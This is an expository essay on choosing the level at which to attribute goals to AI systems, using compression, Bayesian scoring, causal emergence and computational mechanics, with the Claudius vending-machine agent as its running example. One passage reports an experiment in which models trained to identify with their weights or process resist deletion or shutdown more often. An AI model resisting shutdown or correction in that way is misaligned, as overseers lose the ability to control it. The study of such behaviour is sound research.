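# Deciding at which level an AI system has goals: criteria from compression and prediction

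## Goals, levels of description and code length

To attribute a goal to a system is to claim that it behaves as if it optimised something. For example, someone might say that a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees, or that a chess program tries to win. People make such claims to help them predict what the system will do. Someone who knows that a program plays to win can often guess its next move without reading its code. Each claim is about a particular thing, called its bearer, and uses some vocabulary to describe what that thing does. A level of description is a choice of variables for a system and of how finely to divide each one. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many fine states to one coarse state, as "the room is cold" covers countless arrangements of air molecules.

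Choosing a level of description causes little trouble for thermostats but more for AI systems built on language models, because a goal that fits one layer of such a system may fit another badly. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed criteria for when to attribute a goal to a system, many of them based on how well the goal compresses or predicts the system's behaviour. It is an open question whether these criteria pick out one level or leave several that fit equally well but correspond to different goals.

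### One shop at four levels

The AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs connected the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a small vending machine in Anthropic's office and named the shopkeeper Claudius. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Willison reproduced part of its instructions, which told it that it owned the machine and that its task was to generate profits. Claudius gave discounts indiscriminately and handed out too many free items, so Anthropic later placed a second AI agent above it, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which had to approve every financial decision. The news site The Decoder reported that direct discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but called the results mixed.

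A language model can first be described at the level of its network, where the variables are the weights (the network's numerical parameters) and the internal activations. The network turns a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. The nearest thing to a goal at this level is accurate text prediction, and perhaps no goal fits at all. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) warn in *The Persona Selection Model* that attributing goals or values to the network itself may be a mistake, but they think it sensible to attribute them to the characters in the text it generates.

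The trained policy is the same network described as a rule that gives the probability of each action, such as setting a price, in each situation, such as a customer's request or a stock list. A policy that keeps granting discounts looks more like one that pleases whoever is asking than one that makes money. The character is Claudius, the persona whose words the model produces, a shop owner told to make a profit. Someone predicting what Claudius will write about margins might do well to assume the profit goal, even while the prices are evidence against it. The group consists of Claudius, Seymour Cash and the channels between them, and its variables are revenue, approvals and discounts. The profit goal fits the group better than it fitted Claudius alone.

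Where one draws a system's boundary also changes what counts as a loss to it. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) point out that deleting a checkpoint, a saved set of weights, is destruction if "I" means the weights, a downsizing if it means the model family, and no loss if it means a goal that some other system still pursues. They trained copies of five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five meanings of "I", after removing any preference, intention or value judgement from the dialogues. Copies that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Copies that identified with their running process rejected its termination 52 points more often, and copies that identified with their goal rejected a replacement goal only 8 points more often.

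The resistance was mostly specific to the trained meaning, since 14 of the 20 changes in resistance to other modifications were negative. It also followed the definition closely, as the copies that identified with their weights approved a shutdown 74% of the time when an identical deployment would take over and 18% when an unrelated one would. These results come from choices among labelled options in written scenarios, so they are evidence of what the models choose in text but only weak evidence of what the models would do with control of real servers.

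### The physical, design and intentional stances

The idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behavior goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state. This works in principle for everything the machine does, including breakdowns, but there are too many variables for a person to calculate with. From the design stance, one relies on knowing what the parts are for, including the program, and assumes that each part does its job. Dennett noted that this stance comes at several levels of abstraction, since the smallest parts in the design may be transistors, multipliers or whole strategy generators. From the intentional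 stance, one treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out the best move given its goals and information, and predicts that move. The prediction fails if the machine breaks, or if it is intact but plays badly.

An intentional prediction depends on goals, constraints and information together, so when it fails, the observer can revise any of them. Perhaps the program does not want the knight, or has no information about the threat to its queen. Dennett accepted that attributions of belief and desire are circular in this way, but he based them on a creature's survival needs, regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection had designed it well. A vending-machine agent has no evolutionary history to provide survival needs or justify the assumption of good design, so attributions to it must rely more on its observed behaviour.

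Dennett also regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. This makes agency look like a fact about observers, a conclusion List (2025) argues against in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He holds that the success of the intentional stance is evidence of agency but does not constitute it, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He also attributes agency to the AI system as a whole, not to the computer that implements it. The claim that a system behaves as if it optimised a utility function is compatible with either view, and both views need a way to tell a good intentional description from a bad one.

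### The bar code and the bit map

Dennett (1991) proposed in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data, whether or not anyone has found it, is shorter than the bit map, the record that lists every dot in turn. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when the shortest algorithm that specifies it has about as many bits as the series itself.

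Dennett illustrated the criterion with six printed frames, A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, so its bit map takes 900 bits. A single program produced all six. It printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, a pattern Dennett called bar code, and then corrupted some of the dots. Notes on the paper's reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence* (2008) give the noise rates as 25% for A and C, 10% for B, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F.

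To transmit a frame, one can state the pattern and then correct the exceptions. Dennett imagined listing them by position ("dots 57, 88 ..."). A position among 900 takes ten bits, so the nine or so errors in frame D cost about 90 bits. But the ninety errors in frame B would cost 900 bits, as much as the bit map, although anyone can see the bars. A better code makes use of the error rate. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, a correct dot costs −log₂(1 − p) bits and a wrong one costs −log₂ p. In frame D that comes to 891 correct dots at 0.0145 bits and nine wrong ones at 6.64 bits, or 73 bits in all. For any noise rate, the expected cost of the whole frame is

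900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)].

These bit counts follow from Dennett's frames, but he did not give the counts himself. The last column of the table adds 40 bits for stating the pattern and the noise rate. The 40 bits is an invented but plausible figure.

| Frame | Noise | Expected wrong dots | Bits for the errors | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 113 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 462 |
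| A, C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 770 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 863 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 940 |

The total is a two-part description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to record the data given the model. For frame F, the total exceeds 900 bits, so bar code is no longer a pattern in F under this encoding, even though the same program printed F.

Two-part code lengths can also be used to judge whether a more detailed pattern shortens the total description. Suppose, as Dennett did, that someone finds a regularity in the noise of frame E that lowers the error rate to 5%. Encoding the errors then takes 258 bits instead of 823, so the refinement shortens the total if stating it takes fewer than 565 extra bits. Dennett did not choose between patterns by bit count alone, since a cruder pattern may be more useful when one has to predict quickly. He also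 accepted that conflicting patterns can be equally real in the same data.

Comparing code lengths is meaningful only if the code is general. Calling a frame "F" seems to transmit it in one letter, but a receiver who must be ready for any possible frame needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, so each name takes 900 bits. Similarly, a goal such as "wants to do whatever Claudius does" is short only because it leaves out what Claudius does.

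Dennett extended the argument from dots to goals using the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule about their neighbours. In principle, one can build a computer that plays chess out of the shapes that move across this grid. The rule predicts every cell perfectly, but an observer who recognises the chess player can instead ask what White's best move is, and avoid calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of generations.

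Unlike the bar code with its exceptions, which restores every dot, the chess description gives the next move and leaves most of the cells unspecified. Code lengths at two levels are therefore comparable only if both descriptions have to reproduce the same data, since otherwise the coarser one is shorter simply because it records less. Much of the saving from the chess description is also in calculation rather than in bits, because the rule of Life is itself very short.

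### From a goal to probabilities

A goal has to yield probabilities before anyone can measure its code length. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formally describes a device directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the utility function it optimises. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the system is taken to prefer. Here it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history of inputs and outputs.

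A utility function on its own picks out only the best action. If it gave every other action probability zero, one slip would refute it. Modellers therefore add an allowance for error, and a common choice is the soft-optimal rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s)).

Here EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. If two actions have expected utilities of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one with probability 0.5 at β = 0, about 0.73 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.99 at β = 5. Doubling every utility while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish strong preferences with a low β from weak preferences with a high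 β.

In the shop example, with invented numbers, twenty customers ask for a discount and Claudius grants sixteen. One hypothesis is that Claudius wants profit, so refusing is worth 1 and granting 0. Another is that it wants to please the customer, which reverses the two values. At β = 2, the higher-valued action takes 0.18 bits to record and the lower-valued action takes 3.07. Recording all twenty decisions therefore takes 49.8 bits under the profit hypothesis and 15.2 under the pleasing hypothesis. Assigning even odds to each decision would take 20 bits, so the profit hypothesis predicts the decisions worse than chance.

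If the bearer is instead Claudius together with Seymour Cash, and the pair grants three requests out of twenty, in line with the reported fall of 80%, then encoding the decisions takes 12.3 bits under the profit goal and 52.7 under the pleasing goal. Changing the bearer therefore reverses which goal gives the shorter code.

The device description "grants a discount with probability 0.8" records Claudius's twenty decisions in 14.4 bits, slightly fewer than the pleasing goal. Setting β to 1.39 raises the pleasing goal's error rate a little, so that it also gives each grant a probability of 0.8 and takes 14.4 bits. The two descriptions then make the same predictions on these data. They can differ only in how long each takes to state, or in what they predict for situations that the twenty requests did not cover.

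### Why a short description is a probable one

Code lengths can be converted to probabilities and back because each codeword limits which others can be used. If no codeword may be the start of another, using "0" as a codeword rules out half of all longer strings, using "10" rules out a quarter, and using a codeword of n bits rules out a fraction 2⁻ⁿ. The code that is shortest on average gives shorter codewords to more probable outcomes, ideally −log₂ P bits to an outcome with probability P.

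Bayes' rule says that the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave the data. Let L(H) be the number of bits needed to state H, and give H a prior of 2 to the power −L(H). Let L(D | H) be the code length of the data under H. Then

P(H | D) ∝ 2^(−L(H)) × 2^(−L(D | H)) = 2^(−[L(H) + L(D | H)]).

The exponent is the negative of the two-part description length, so the hypothesis with the shortest total description is also the most probable. Each bit by which one hypothesis's total description is shorter than another's doubles the odds in its favor.

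In the first version of the shop, the pleasing goal encodes the twenty decisions in 34.6 fewer bits than the profit goal does. If the two goals take equally long to state, the odds in favour of the pleasing goal are about 26 billion to one. These odds are unreliable because the calculation treats the decisions as independent once the goal is given, although one persistent customer may have made several of the requests. It also compares only two hypotheses, both of which might be poor.

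Orseau and colleagues use this kind of prior for devices. They weight each device by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, and average the predictions. The average needs at most ℓ more bits to encode any data than a single device of length ℓ does, so the penalty for complexity does not grow with the record. A description that takes 100 extra bits to state but saves half a bit per action recovers those bits after 200 actions. The penalty may therefore decide the result in a record of twenty decisions, but it hardly matters in a record of a million.

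### The shortest program and the machine that runs it

All this assumes an agreed way of measuring how long a hypothesis is. Kolmogorov complexity offers a general one. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x on a reference machine U is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A clean bar-code frame has low complexity because a few instructions can print it. Most possible 900-dot frames have a complexity near or above 900 bits. Dennett remarked that a computer's "random" number generator is really a short function, so a program containing the bar-code rule, the generator and its starting value could print frame F exactly, perhaps in fewer than 900 bits. Under a literal reading of the 1991 criterion, F may then contain a real pattern, though one that no code based on error rates would capture. The philosopher Martínez and a co-author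 have since derived a criterion for real patterns from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another as input.

The measure depends on the machine. An object that takes ten bits on a machine with a built-in bar-code instruction may take hundreds on another. The dependence has a limit, however, because any universal machine U can run an interpreter for any other machine V. If that interpreter takes c bits, then for every x

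K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

and c does not depend on x. With an interpreter of 2,000 bits, the choice of machine could not overturn a lead of a million bits. It could easily overturn the 34.6 bits in the shop.

The same reasoning weakens the distinction between agents and devices. A program that takes any utility function and works out the best actions is itself a fixed-length interpreter. As Orseau and colleagues point out, one can therefore describe any agent as a device by adding at most the length of that interpreter to the description. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program returns the right value for every object. In practice, researchers measure lengths in a restricted language for goals and devices, so each result carries the biases of the language they chose.

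### Observing a variable and setting it

A short, accurate description can still credit the wrong cause. Suppose Claudius refuses most discounts on days when Seymour Cash sends it a stern message. The message may seem to activate a profit goal, but Seymour Cash may send such messages mainly on busy days, when Claudius refuses more requests whatever anyone tells it.

In a numerical version of that second story, half of all days are busy. The message goes out on 90% of busy days and 10% of quiet ones, and Claudius refuses 80% of requests on busy days and 20% on quiet ones. Someone who observes a message should then expect a refusal with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and someone who observes no message should expect one with probability 0.26. If an experimenter instead decides by coin toss whether the message goes out, the probability of refusal is 0.5 whether or not it does. Setting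 a variable this way, instead of just observing its value, is an intervention. The observed probability is usually written P(refusal | message), and the probability under intervention is written P(refusal | do(message)).

List's account of control includes a related test. A mental state causes an action in the relevant sense if the action would not have occurred without the state, and would still have occurred with it in other similar circumstances. He argues that the variables that pass this test for human actions are often high-level ones, because a slightly different microstate of the brain would have produced the same action. If the same holds for an AI system, interventions could favour a coarse level even where a finer one predicts just as well. Hao and Ho's experiment is also an intervention, since they gave each model a self-description and measured what changed, rather than comparing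 models that already described themselves differently.

### The order of work

These tools combine into a procedure for testing a claim that some system has some goal.

1. Fix the bearer and the variables. In the shop this means deciding whether the claim is about the network, the policy, Claudius or the group, and which record of behaviour every description must account for.
2. Write the rival descriptions. These should include the proposed goal with a choice rule, at least one other goal, a device and pure chance.
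3. Score each description by adding up −log₂ of the probability that it gave to every recorded action.
4. Charge for complexity by adding the bits needed to state the description, including any beliefs it attributes and the value of β. Use one language for all the rivals, chosen before looking at the scores. This step has to catch utility functions that merely restate a policy.
5. Intervene on the variables that the leading descriptions treat as causes, and check that behaviour changes as each of them predicts.
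6. Test the survivors in new situations, chosen so that the remaining goals recommend different actions. A shopkeeper that wants profit and one that wants to please will part ways over a large order from a customer who insists on paying below cost.
7. Report ties. If two descriptions still differ by less than a change of language could account for, the result consists of both descriptions and the goal that each one names.

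## Choosing coarse variables by effective information

Testing a goal attribution starts with choosing a level of description. Even a system with only eight states offers many options, because those states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed choosing the level at which setting the system's state gives the most information about what it does next. They named the theory causal emergence because a coarse description sometimes scores higher on this measure than a finer one.

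### Setting every state in turn

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains the measure behind the rule, effective information, for systems that move from state to state in discrete steps. An experimenter puts the system in each of its n states equally often and records what follows. Let p(j | do(i)) be the probability that state j follows when the experimenter sets state i, and let p̄(j) be the average of that probability over all n settings. Effective information is then

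EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j | do(i)) × log₂ [p(j | do(i)) / p̄(j)].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of next states given state i from the average distribution of next states. It is the expected number of bits saved in encoding the next state if we know the system started in state i.

Effective information is low if the same state can lead to many successors, or if many states lead to the same one. Determinism and degeneracy measure these two effects. With H for entropy, the average code length of a distribution under its own best code,

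determinism = 1 − (average H of what follows each state) / log₂ n,

degeneracy = 1 − H(p̄) / log₂ n,

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Determinism is 1 if every state has one certain successor, and 0 if every state can lead to any state with equal probability. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor. *Emergence as the conversion of information* uses the same split but leaves out the division by log₂ n, so both quantities are in bits. The highest possible score is log₂ n, which a system reaches when every state leads with certainty to a successor that no other state shares.

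A system with no randomness can still have low effective information. Hoel gives the example of a network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs were on. Many of the network's states lead to the same next state, so its degeneracy is 0.59 and its effective information is only 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. A coarser description of the same network has no degeneracy and 3 bits of effective information.

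### Eight states or two

Hoel's simplest example is a chain of eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, and the eighth state always leads back to itself.

If the experimenter sets all eight states equally often, each of the eight also follows equally often, so p̄ is 1/8 throughout and degeneracy is 0. After one of the first seven states, each possible successor has probability 1/7 instead of 1/8, which saves log₂(8/7) = 0.193 bits. After the eighth state the successor is certain, which saves log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The average is

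EI = (7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 = 0.544 bits,

although Hoel's paper gives 0.55.

We can merge the first seven states into one coarse state, A, and call the eighth B. To set A, the experimenter picks one of its seven fine states at random. Each coarse state always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A and B half the time each, knowing the starting state removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, whichever was set, so effective information is 1 bit.

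The coarse level scores higher because merging removes more noise than variety. The fine description has eight possible settings, worth 3 bits, but randomness among the seven states destroys 2.46 of those bits on average. The coarse description has only two settings, worth 1 bit, but loses none of it to randomness.

Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy channel, where a sender may get more information through by using a few easily distinguished signals than by using every available signal. The channel's capacity is the most information per use that the sender can get through by choosing how often to send each signal. This chain has a capacity of 1 bit, which the two-state description reaches.

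### How often to set each state

Merging the seven states also changes how often the experimenter sets each state. The experimenter sets the eighth state in one trial out of eight at the fine level, but in one out of two at the coarse level. If the experimenter keeps the original frequencies after merging, setting A in 7/8 of trials and B in 1/8, the coarse description gives 0.544 bits, the same as the fine one. If the experimenter instead sets the eighth state half the time at the fine level and divides the other half equally among the seven, the fine description also gives 1 bit.

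The whole gain in this example therefore comes from the new frequencies. The same is true of any such gain, because merging states under fixed frequencies can never increase the information that one state gives about the next. Critics of the theory regard the uniform distribution as an artificial addition, since it depends on which states the analyst listed and need not resemble how often the system actually enters each state.

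*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) defends weighting all states at a level equally as the equivalent of a randomised trial at that level. To measure what a light switch does, one compares up with down, without counting the atoms in either position. This is sensible for a switch, but it presupposes that up and down are the right states to compare. Hoel also suggested in 2016 that natural influences on some systems may occur with frequencies that match a coarse level. Whether that is true of a particular system is an empirical question that the transition probabilities alone cannot settle.

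The rule can also merge states that behave very differently. A simplified version of Claudius, with invented numbers, has three states: it has just granted a discount, it has just refused one, or the vending machine is permanently out of service. After either decision, Claudius does the opposite next time with probability 0.7. The three-state description scores 0.997 bits. Merging the grant and the refusal into one state, "in service", scores 1 bit, so the rule discards the difference between granting and refusing discounts, even though the profit goal and the pleasing goal differ on whether to grant them. If the probability is 0.71 instead, the three-state description scores 1.006 bits and the rule keeps it.

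Setting the machine to "in service" is also ambiguous, because what Claudius does next depends on whether the experimenter produced that state with a grant or a refusal. The theory handles this by averaging the two. Causal states, which group histories only if they give the same probabilities for the future, would separate grants from refusals in both versions.

The preferred level can also change with the time step. If Claudius reverses itself with probability 0.8, the three-state description scores 1.10 bits over one decision, higher than the merged description. Over two decisions, Claudius ends up where it started 68% of the time, the three-state score drops to 0.98 bits, and the merged description scores higher. An analyst who chooses variables before looking two steps ahead therefore ends up with different variables from one who looks ahead first.

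*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that the original rule does not check whether the coarse dynamics agree with the fine ones. Later researchers added a requirement that coarse states predict the fine states to a set accuracy. "In service" passes the first test because it always leads to itself, but it does poorly on the second because it gives even odds on whether Claudius grants or refuses. The added requirement could preserve the distinction, but only if the analyst sets the required accuracy high enough.

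Philosophers also dispute whether a higher coarse score amounts to emergence. The fine description fixes the coarse one, so the gain may only reflect which experiments an observer finds informative. The computer scientist Aaronson argued in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that an orthodox reductionist could accept all of this, since higher levels are useful for prediction. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that the criticism rests on a misunderstanding of the theory. Choosing variables for a goal attribution does not require settling this dispute, because a level that is merely useful may be good enough. But usefulness depends on what one wants to predict, which isn't a factor in effective information.

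### Causal Emergence 2.0

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), later published in a journal as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), revised the theory. The revision drops the factor log₂ n, so a level's score is determinism minus degeneracy. It also follows a path from the finest description to a coarse one and credits each level with the amount by which it raises the score, whereas the earlier version picked a single best level.

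The table applies this to the eight-state chain, merging the seven random states one at a time. The figures follow from Hoel's definitions, but he did not work through this example in the revision.

| States left | Effective information (bits) | Revised score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.18 | – |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
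| 3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

More than half of the total gain comes from the last merger, which Hoel calls a top-heavy pattern. He uses the entropy of the gains, which he calls emergent complexity, to measure how evenly they are spread over the levels. Here it is about 2.0 bits, compared with 2.58 for six equal gains. Hoel's own top-heavy example scores 1.67 bits, and a similar system with more structure at intermediate levels scores 2.56.

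The revision also detects levels that the old measure missed. In one example, eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. Effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The revised score rises from 0.33 for the eight states to 1 for the two groups.

Hoel recommends uniform interventions in the new theory but says it no longer depends on them, since gains can appear even when both levels use observed frequencies. *Consilience in Causation* similarly reports cases of causal emergence for every measure of causation it assessed, under several intervention distributions. The eight-state chain shows how such gains can arise. With A set in 7/8 of trials and B in 1/8, both levels carry 0.544 bits. The revised score divides this by log₂ 8 = 3 at the fine level and by log₂ 2 = 1 at the coarse level, so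 it rises from 0.18 to 0.54 only because the maximum is smaller. Dividing by the maximum is reasonable for comparing systems of different sizes, which is why *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, describes the same step. When used to choose between levels of one system, however, it favors descriptions with few states.

The 2025–2026 theory followed one path at a time, and Jansma and Hoel extended it to all paths. They credit a grouping only with what it adds beyond the best of the finer groupings below it. One of their examples has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks, where the system ends up. Of the 52 possible groupings, five add something, and the division into source, cycle and sinks adds the most. They also built systems in which only one coarse level contributes. Their examples have known transition probabilities and at most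 40 states, so applying the method to a language model would require estimating the probabilities and finding a way to search far more groupings.

### Information in the whole that no part carries

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) proposes that causal emergence occurs when a feature of the whole system predicts the system's future in a way that the parts, taken separately, do not. This definition does not require merging states or setting them.

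Rosas and colleagues give an example using parity, which is whether the number of parts switched on is even or odd. Suppose a row of lamps starts in a random configuration, and at each step its parity stays the same with probability 0.9, while everything else about the next configuration is random. No single lamp helps predict the next parity, but the current parity gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about it. They call this causal decoupling. If the parity of all the lamps instead determines the next state of one particular lamp, they call it downward causation.

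In large systems, researchers can use a simpler test. If V is the feature, Xⁱ is the i-th part and I is the information that one variable gives about another, then

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xⁱₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

In the lamp example Ψ is 0.531, and any positive value is enough to establish emergence. A negative value does not rule emergence out, because the sum counts shared information once for each part that has it.

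This approach removes the dispute about how often to set each state, and Rosas and colleagues can apply it to observations alone. But for such data they treat causation as predictive ability, so a stern message that merely coincides with busy days could count as a cause of refusals. Hoel also objects that measures of this kind depend on how varied the recorded data are.

The result also depends on what counts as a part, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge. We can describe two lamps equally well by the state of the first lamp and the parity of the pair, since these two variables determine the states of both lamps. Parity is then one of the parts, so Ψ is 0 and the emergence disappears, although the lamps behave as before.

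### Measurements on neural networks

Researchers have applied both families of measures to artificial neural networks, most of them small. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) tracked effective information and degeneracy in the layers of networks as they learned to classify flowers and handwritten digits. Redundant hidden layers added to the digit network changed very little during training and contributed almost no effective information, so the measure can help identify such layers.

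Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal updates the network. They trained agents on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, using two learning algorithms and two architectures for each, with ten runs of every combination. At 21 points in each run, they froze the network and recorded the activity of a 64-unit layer over ten test episodes, for a total of 50,400 episodes across all runs. Their measure, derived from the one by Rosas and colleagues, adds up what the whole layer predicts about its parts and about itself beyond what the parts predict.

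Early in training, this measure predicted the final reward better than standard statistics of the layer's activity, such as its entropy or effective dimension. Its changes aligned strongly with the long-term growth of reward but not with short-term changes in reward. It was also largely uncorrelated with those statistics, so it seems to measure something they don't.

These results are limited evidence about levels of description. The computation would be intractable for 64 separate units, so Pigozzi and Levin split the layer into two halves and averaged the activity in each. They assumed that the activity followed a joint normal distribution, although 28.5% of the units failed a normality test even after a correction. They did not intervene on the layer to see whether raising the measure improves learning. They also fixed the level in advance instead of comparing levels to find which scores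 best.

*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) compares a learned representation with the individual neurons underneath it by computing Ψ after each pass through the training data. Ψ can be negative in systems with many parts, so the experimenters divide it by its absolute value after the first pass and track the change. This allows comparisons during training and between models, but a rise does not by itself establish that the representation is emergent.

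### A perfect score without a goal

Hoel's 2016 paper describes a dial with 256 positions, each of which sets a light bulb to a different brightness. The effective information from dial to bulb is 8 bits, the maximum for 256 states, compared with 1 bit for an ordinary light switch. The device description "brightness follows the dial" predicts the bulb's behavior perfectly, so there is no need to attribute a goal to the bulb.

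If someone rewires the dial so that turning it up dims the bulb, the score is still 8 bits. Effective information measures how reliably different causes have different effects, regardless of which cause has which effect.

The same is true of decisions in a shop. Suppose one version of Claudius looks like a profit-seeker, refusing every request to buy below cost and accepting all others, while a second version does the reverse and so sells only at a loss. An experimenter who sends each kind of request half the time finds 1 bit of effective information in both. The score is a good reason to include price relative to cost among the variables, and this choice can affect which agents a later causal test finds. But the score gives no reason to prefer one goal to the other, or to attribute a goal at all.

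## Causal states: the smallest model that predicts as well as possible

In the three-state shop, grants and refusals stayed separate under effective information when Claudius reversed itself with probability 0.71, but merged at 0.7. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, separates two situations whenever they give different probabilities for what follows, however small the difference. It would therefore merge grants and refusals only if the probability of a reversal were exactly 0.5. The theory also includes a proof that, for a given set of observations, only one model is both as accurate and as small as possible.

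### Grouping pasts by their futures

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, consider a process that produces one symbol after another, with probabilities that do not drift over time. A predictor sorts the possible pasts into groups and makes the same forecast for every past in a group. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if

P(future | first past) = P(future | second past)

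for every possible future of every length. The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them, make up the epsilon-machine. The current causal state and the next symbol always fix the next causal state, so an observer who knows the state once can keep track of it by reading the symbols.

Suppose a shopkeeper always refuses a discount after granting one, and tosses a fair coin to decide after refusing one. If 0 stands for a grant and 1 for a refusal, this is the golden mean process, a standard example that never has two zeros in a row. It has two causal states. A contains all pasts that end in a refusal, and B contains all pasts that end in a grant, because earlier decisions don't change the forecast. A always follows B and follows A half the time, so its probability a satisfies a = a/2 + (1 − a), which gives 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

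The next decision is worth 1 bit of uncertainty in A and none in B. The entropy rate, the average uncertainty per symbol for someone who knows the past, is therefore 2/3 bit. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states themselves, or how much a predictor must remember on average:

C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, print 0.918 as the entropy rate too, but their own transition probabilities give 2/3.

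In this example the causal state is the last symbol, but in others no fixed number of recent symbols is enough. In the even process, refusals come only in blocks of even length between grants. After an even number of refusals the shopkeeper tosses a coin, and after an odd number it must refuse again. A run of refusals may have begun before the observer's window, however long the window is, so the window may not show whether the count is odd or even. Two causal states are still enough, one for each case. The even process has the same state probabilities, entropy rate and complexity as the golden mean process, so these numbers are not enough to identify the process.

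### Accuracy, size and uniqueness

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no grouping of pasts predicts better than the causal states. Each past belongs to exactly one group, so knowing the group cannot add information to knowing the full past. All the pasts in one causal state give the same forecast, so the state is enough to predict the future as well as the full past does.

They also prove that no equally accurate grouping has a lower complexity. If a group mixes pasts from two causal states, its forecast is a blend of two different distributions. The entropy of a blend is higher than the average entropy of the distributions in it, so the grouping predicts worse than the causal states do. In an equally accurate grouping, each group must therefore lie within a single causal state, so knowing the group is enough to know the causal state. Since a function of a variable never has more entropy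 than the variable, the grouping is at least as complex as the causal states.

Three predictors of the golden mean process illustrate both results. The figures follow from the transition probabilities.

| Grouping of pasts | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next decision (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All pasts together | 0 | 0.918 |
| Last decision (the causal states) | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| Last two decisions | 1.585 | 0.667 |

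The same argument shows that the smallest model is unique. An equally accurate rival's memory equals the complexity of the causal states plus the uncertainty about the rival's group that remains once the causal state is known. If the rival's memory equals that complexity, the remaining uncertainty is zero, so each causal state corresponds to exactly one rival group. The two models then differ only in their labels, except perhaps on pasts with zero probability.

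"Smallest" here refers to memory, which can differ greatly from description length. A shopkeeper that grants exactly every millionth request has a million causal states and a statistical complexity of 19.9 bits, although a very short program describes it. A shopkeeper that grants discounts at random, with a probability specified to a thousand digits, has one causal state and zero statistical complexity, but stating the probability takes thousands of bits. Someone who scores goals by two-part description length therefore cannot simply substitute statistical complexity for the length of the model's description.

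### Systems that respond to inputs

A shopkeeper's decisions depend on what customers ask for, so a model of the decisions alone mixes the shopkeeper's behaviour with the customers'. Barnett and Crutchfield instead group joint pasts, which are histories of both inputs and outputs. Two joint pasts belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every future sequence of inputs. The resulting model is called the epsilon-transducer. Its states are unique and predict the outputs as well as the whole joint past does. They also have the lowest complexity of any equally accurate grouping, whatever the inputs.

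One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples can be restated as one about a shop where customers ask for small or large discounts. The shopkeeper grants a request only if both it and the previous one are small. The transducer has two states, depending on whether the last request was large. If every request is large, the transducer stays in one state and its complexity is 0 bits. Its complexity is 1 bit if large and small requests are equally likely and independent, and 0.469 bits if one in ten is large. To get a single figure for the transducer, Barnett and Crutchfield take the highest complexity that any input process can produce, which is 1 bit here.

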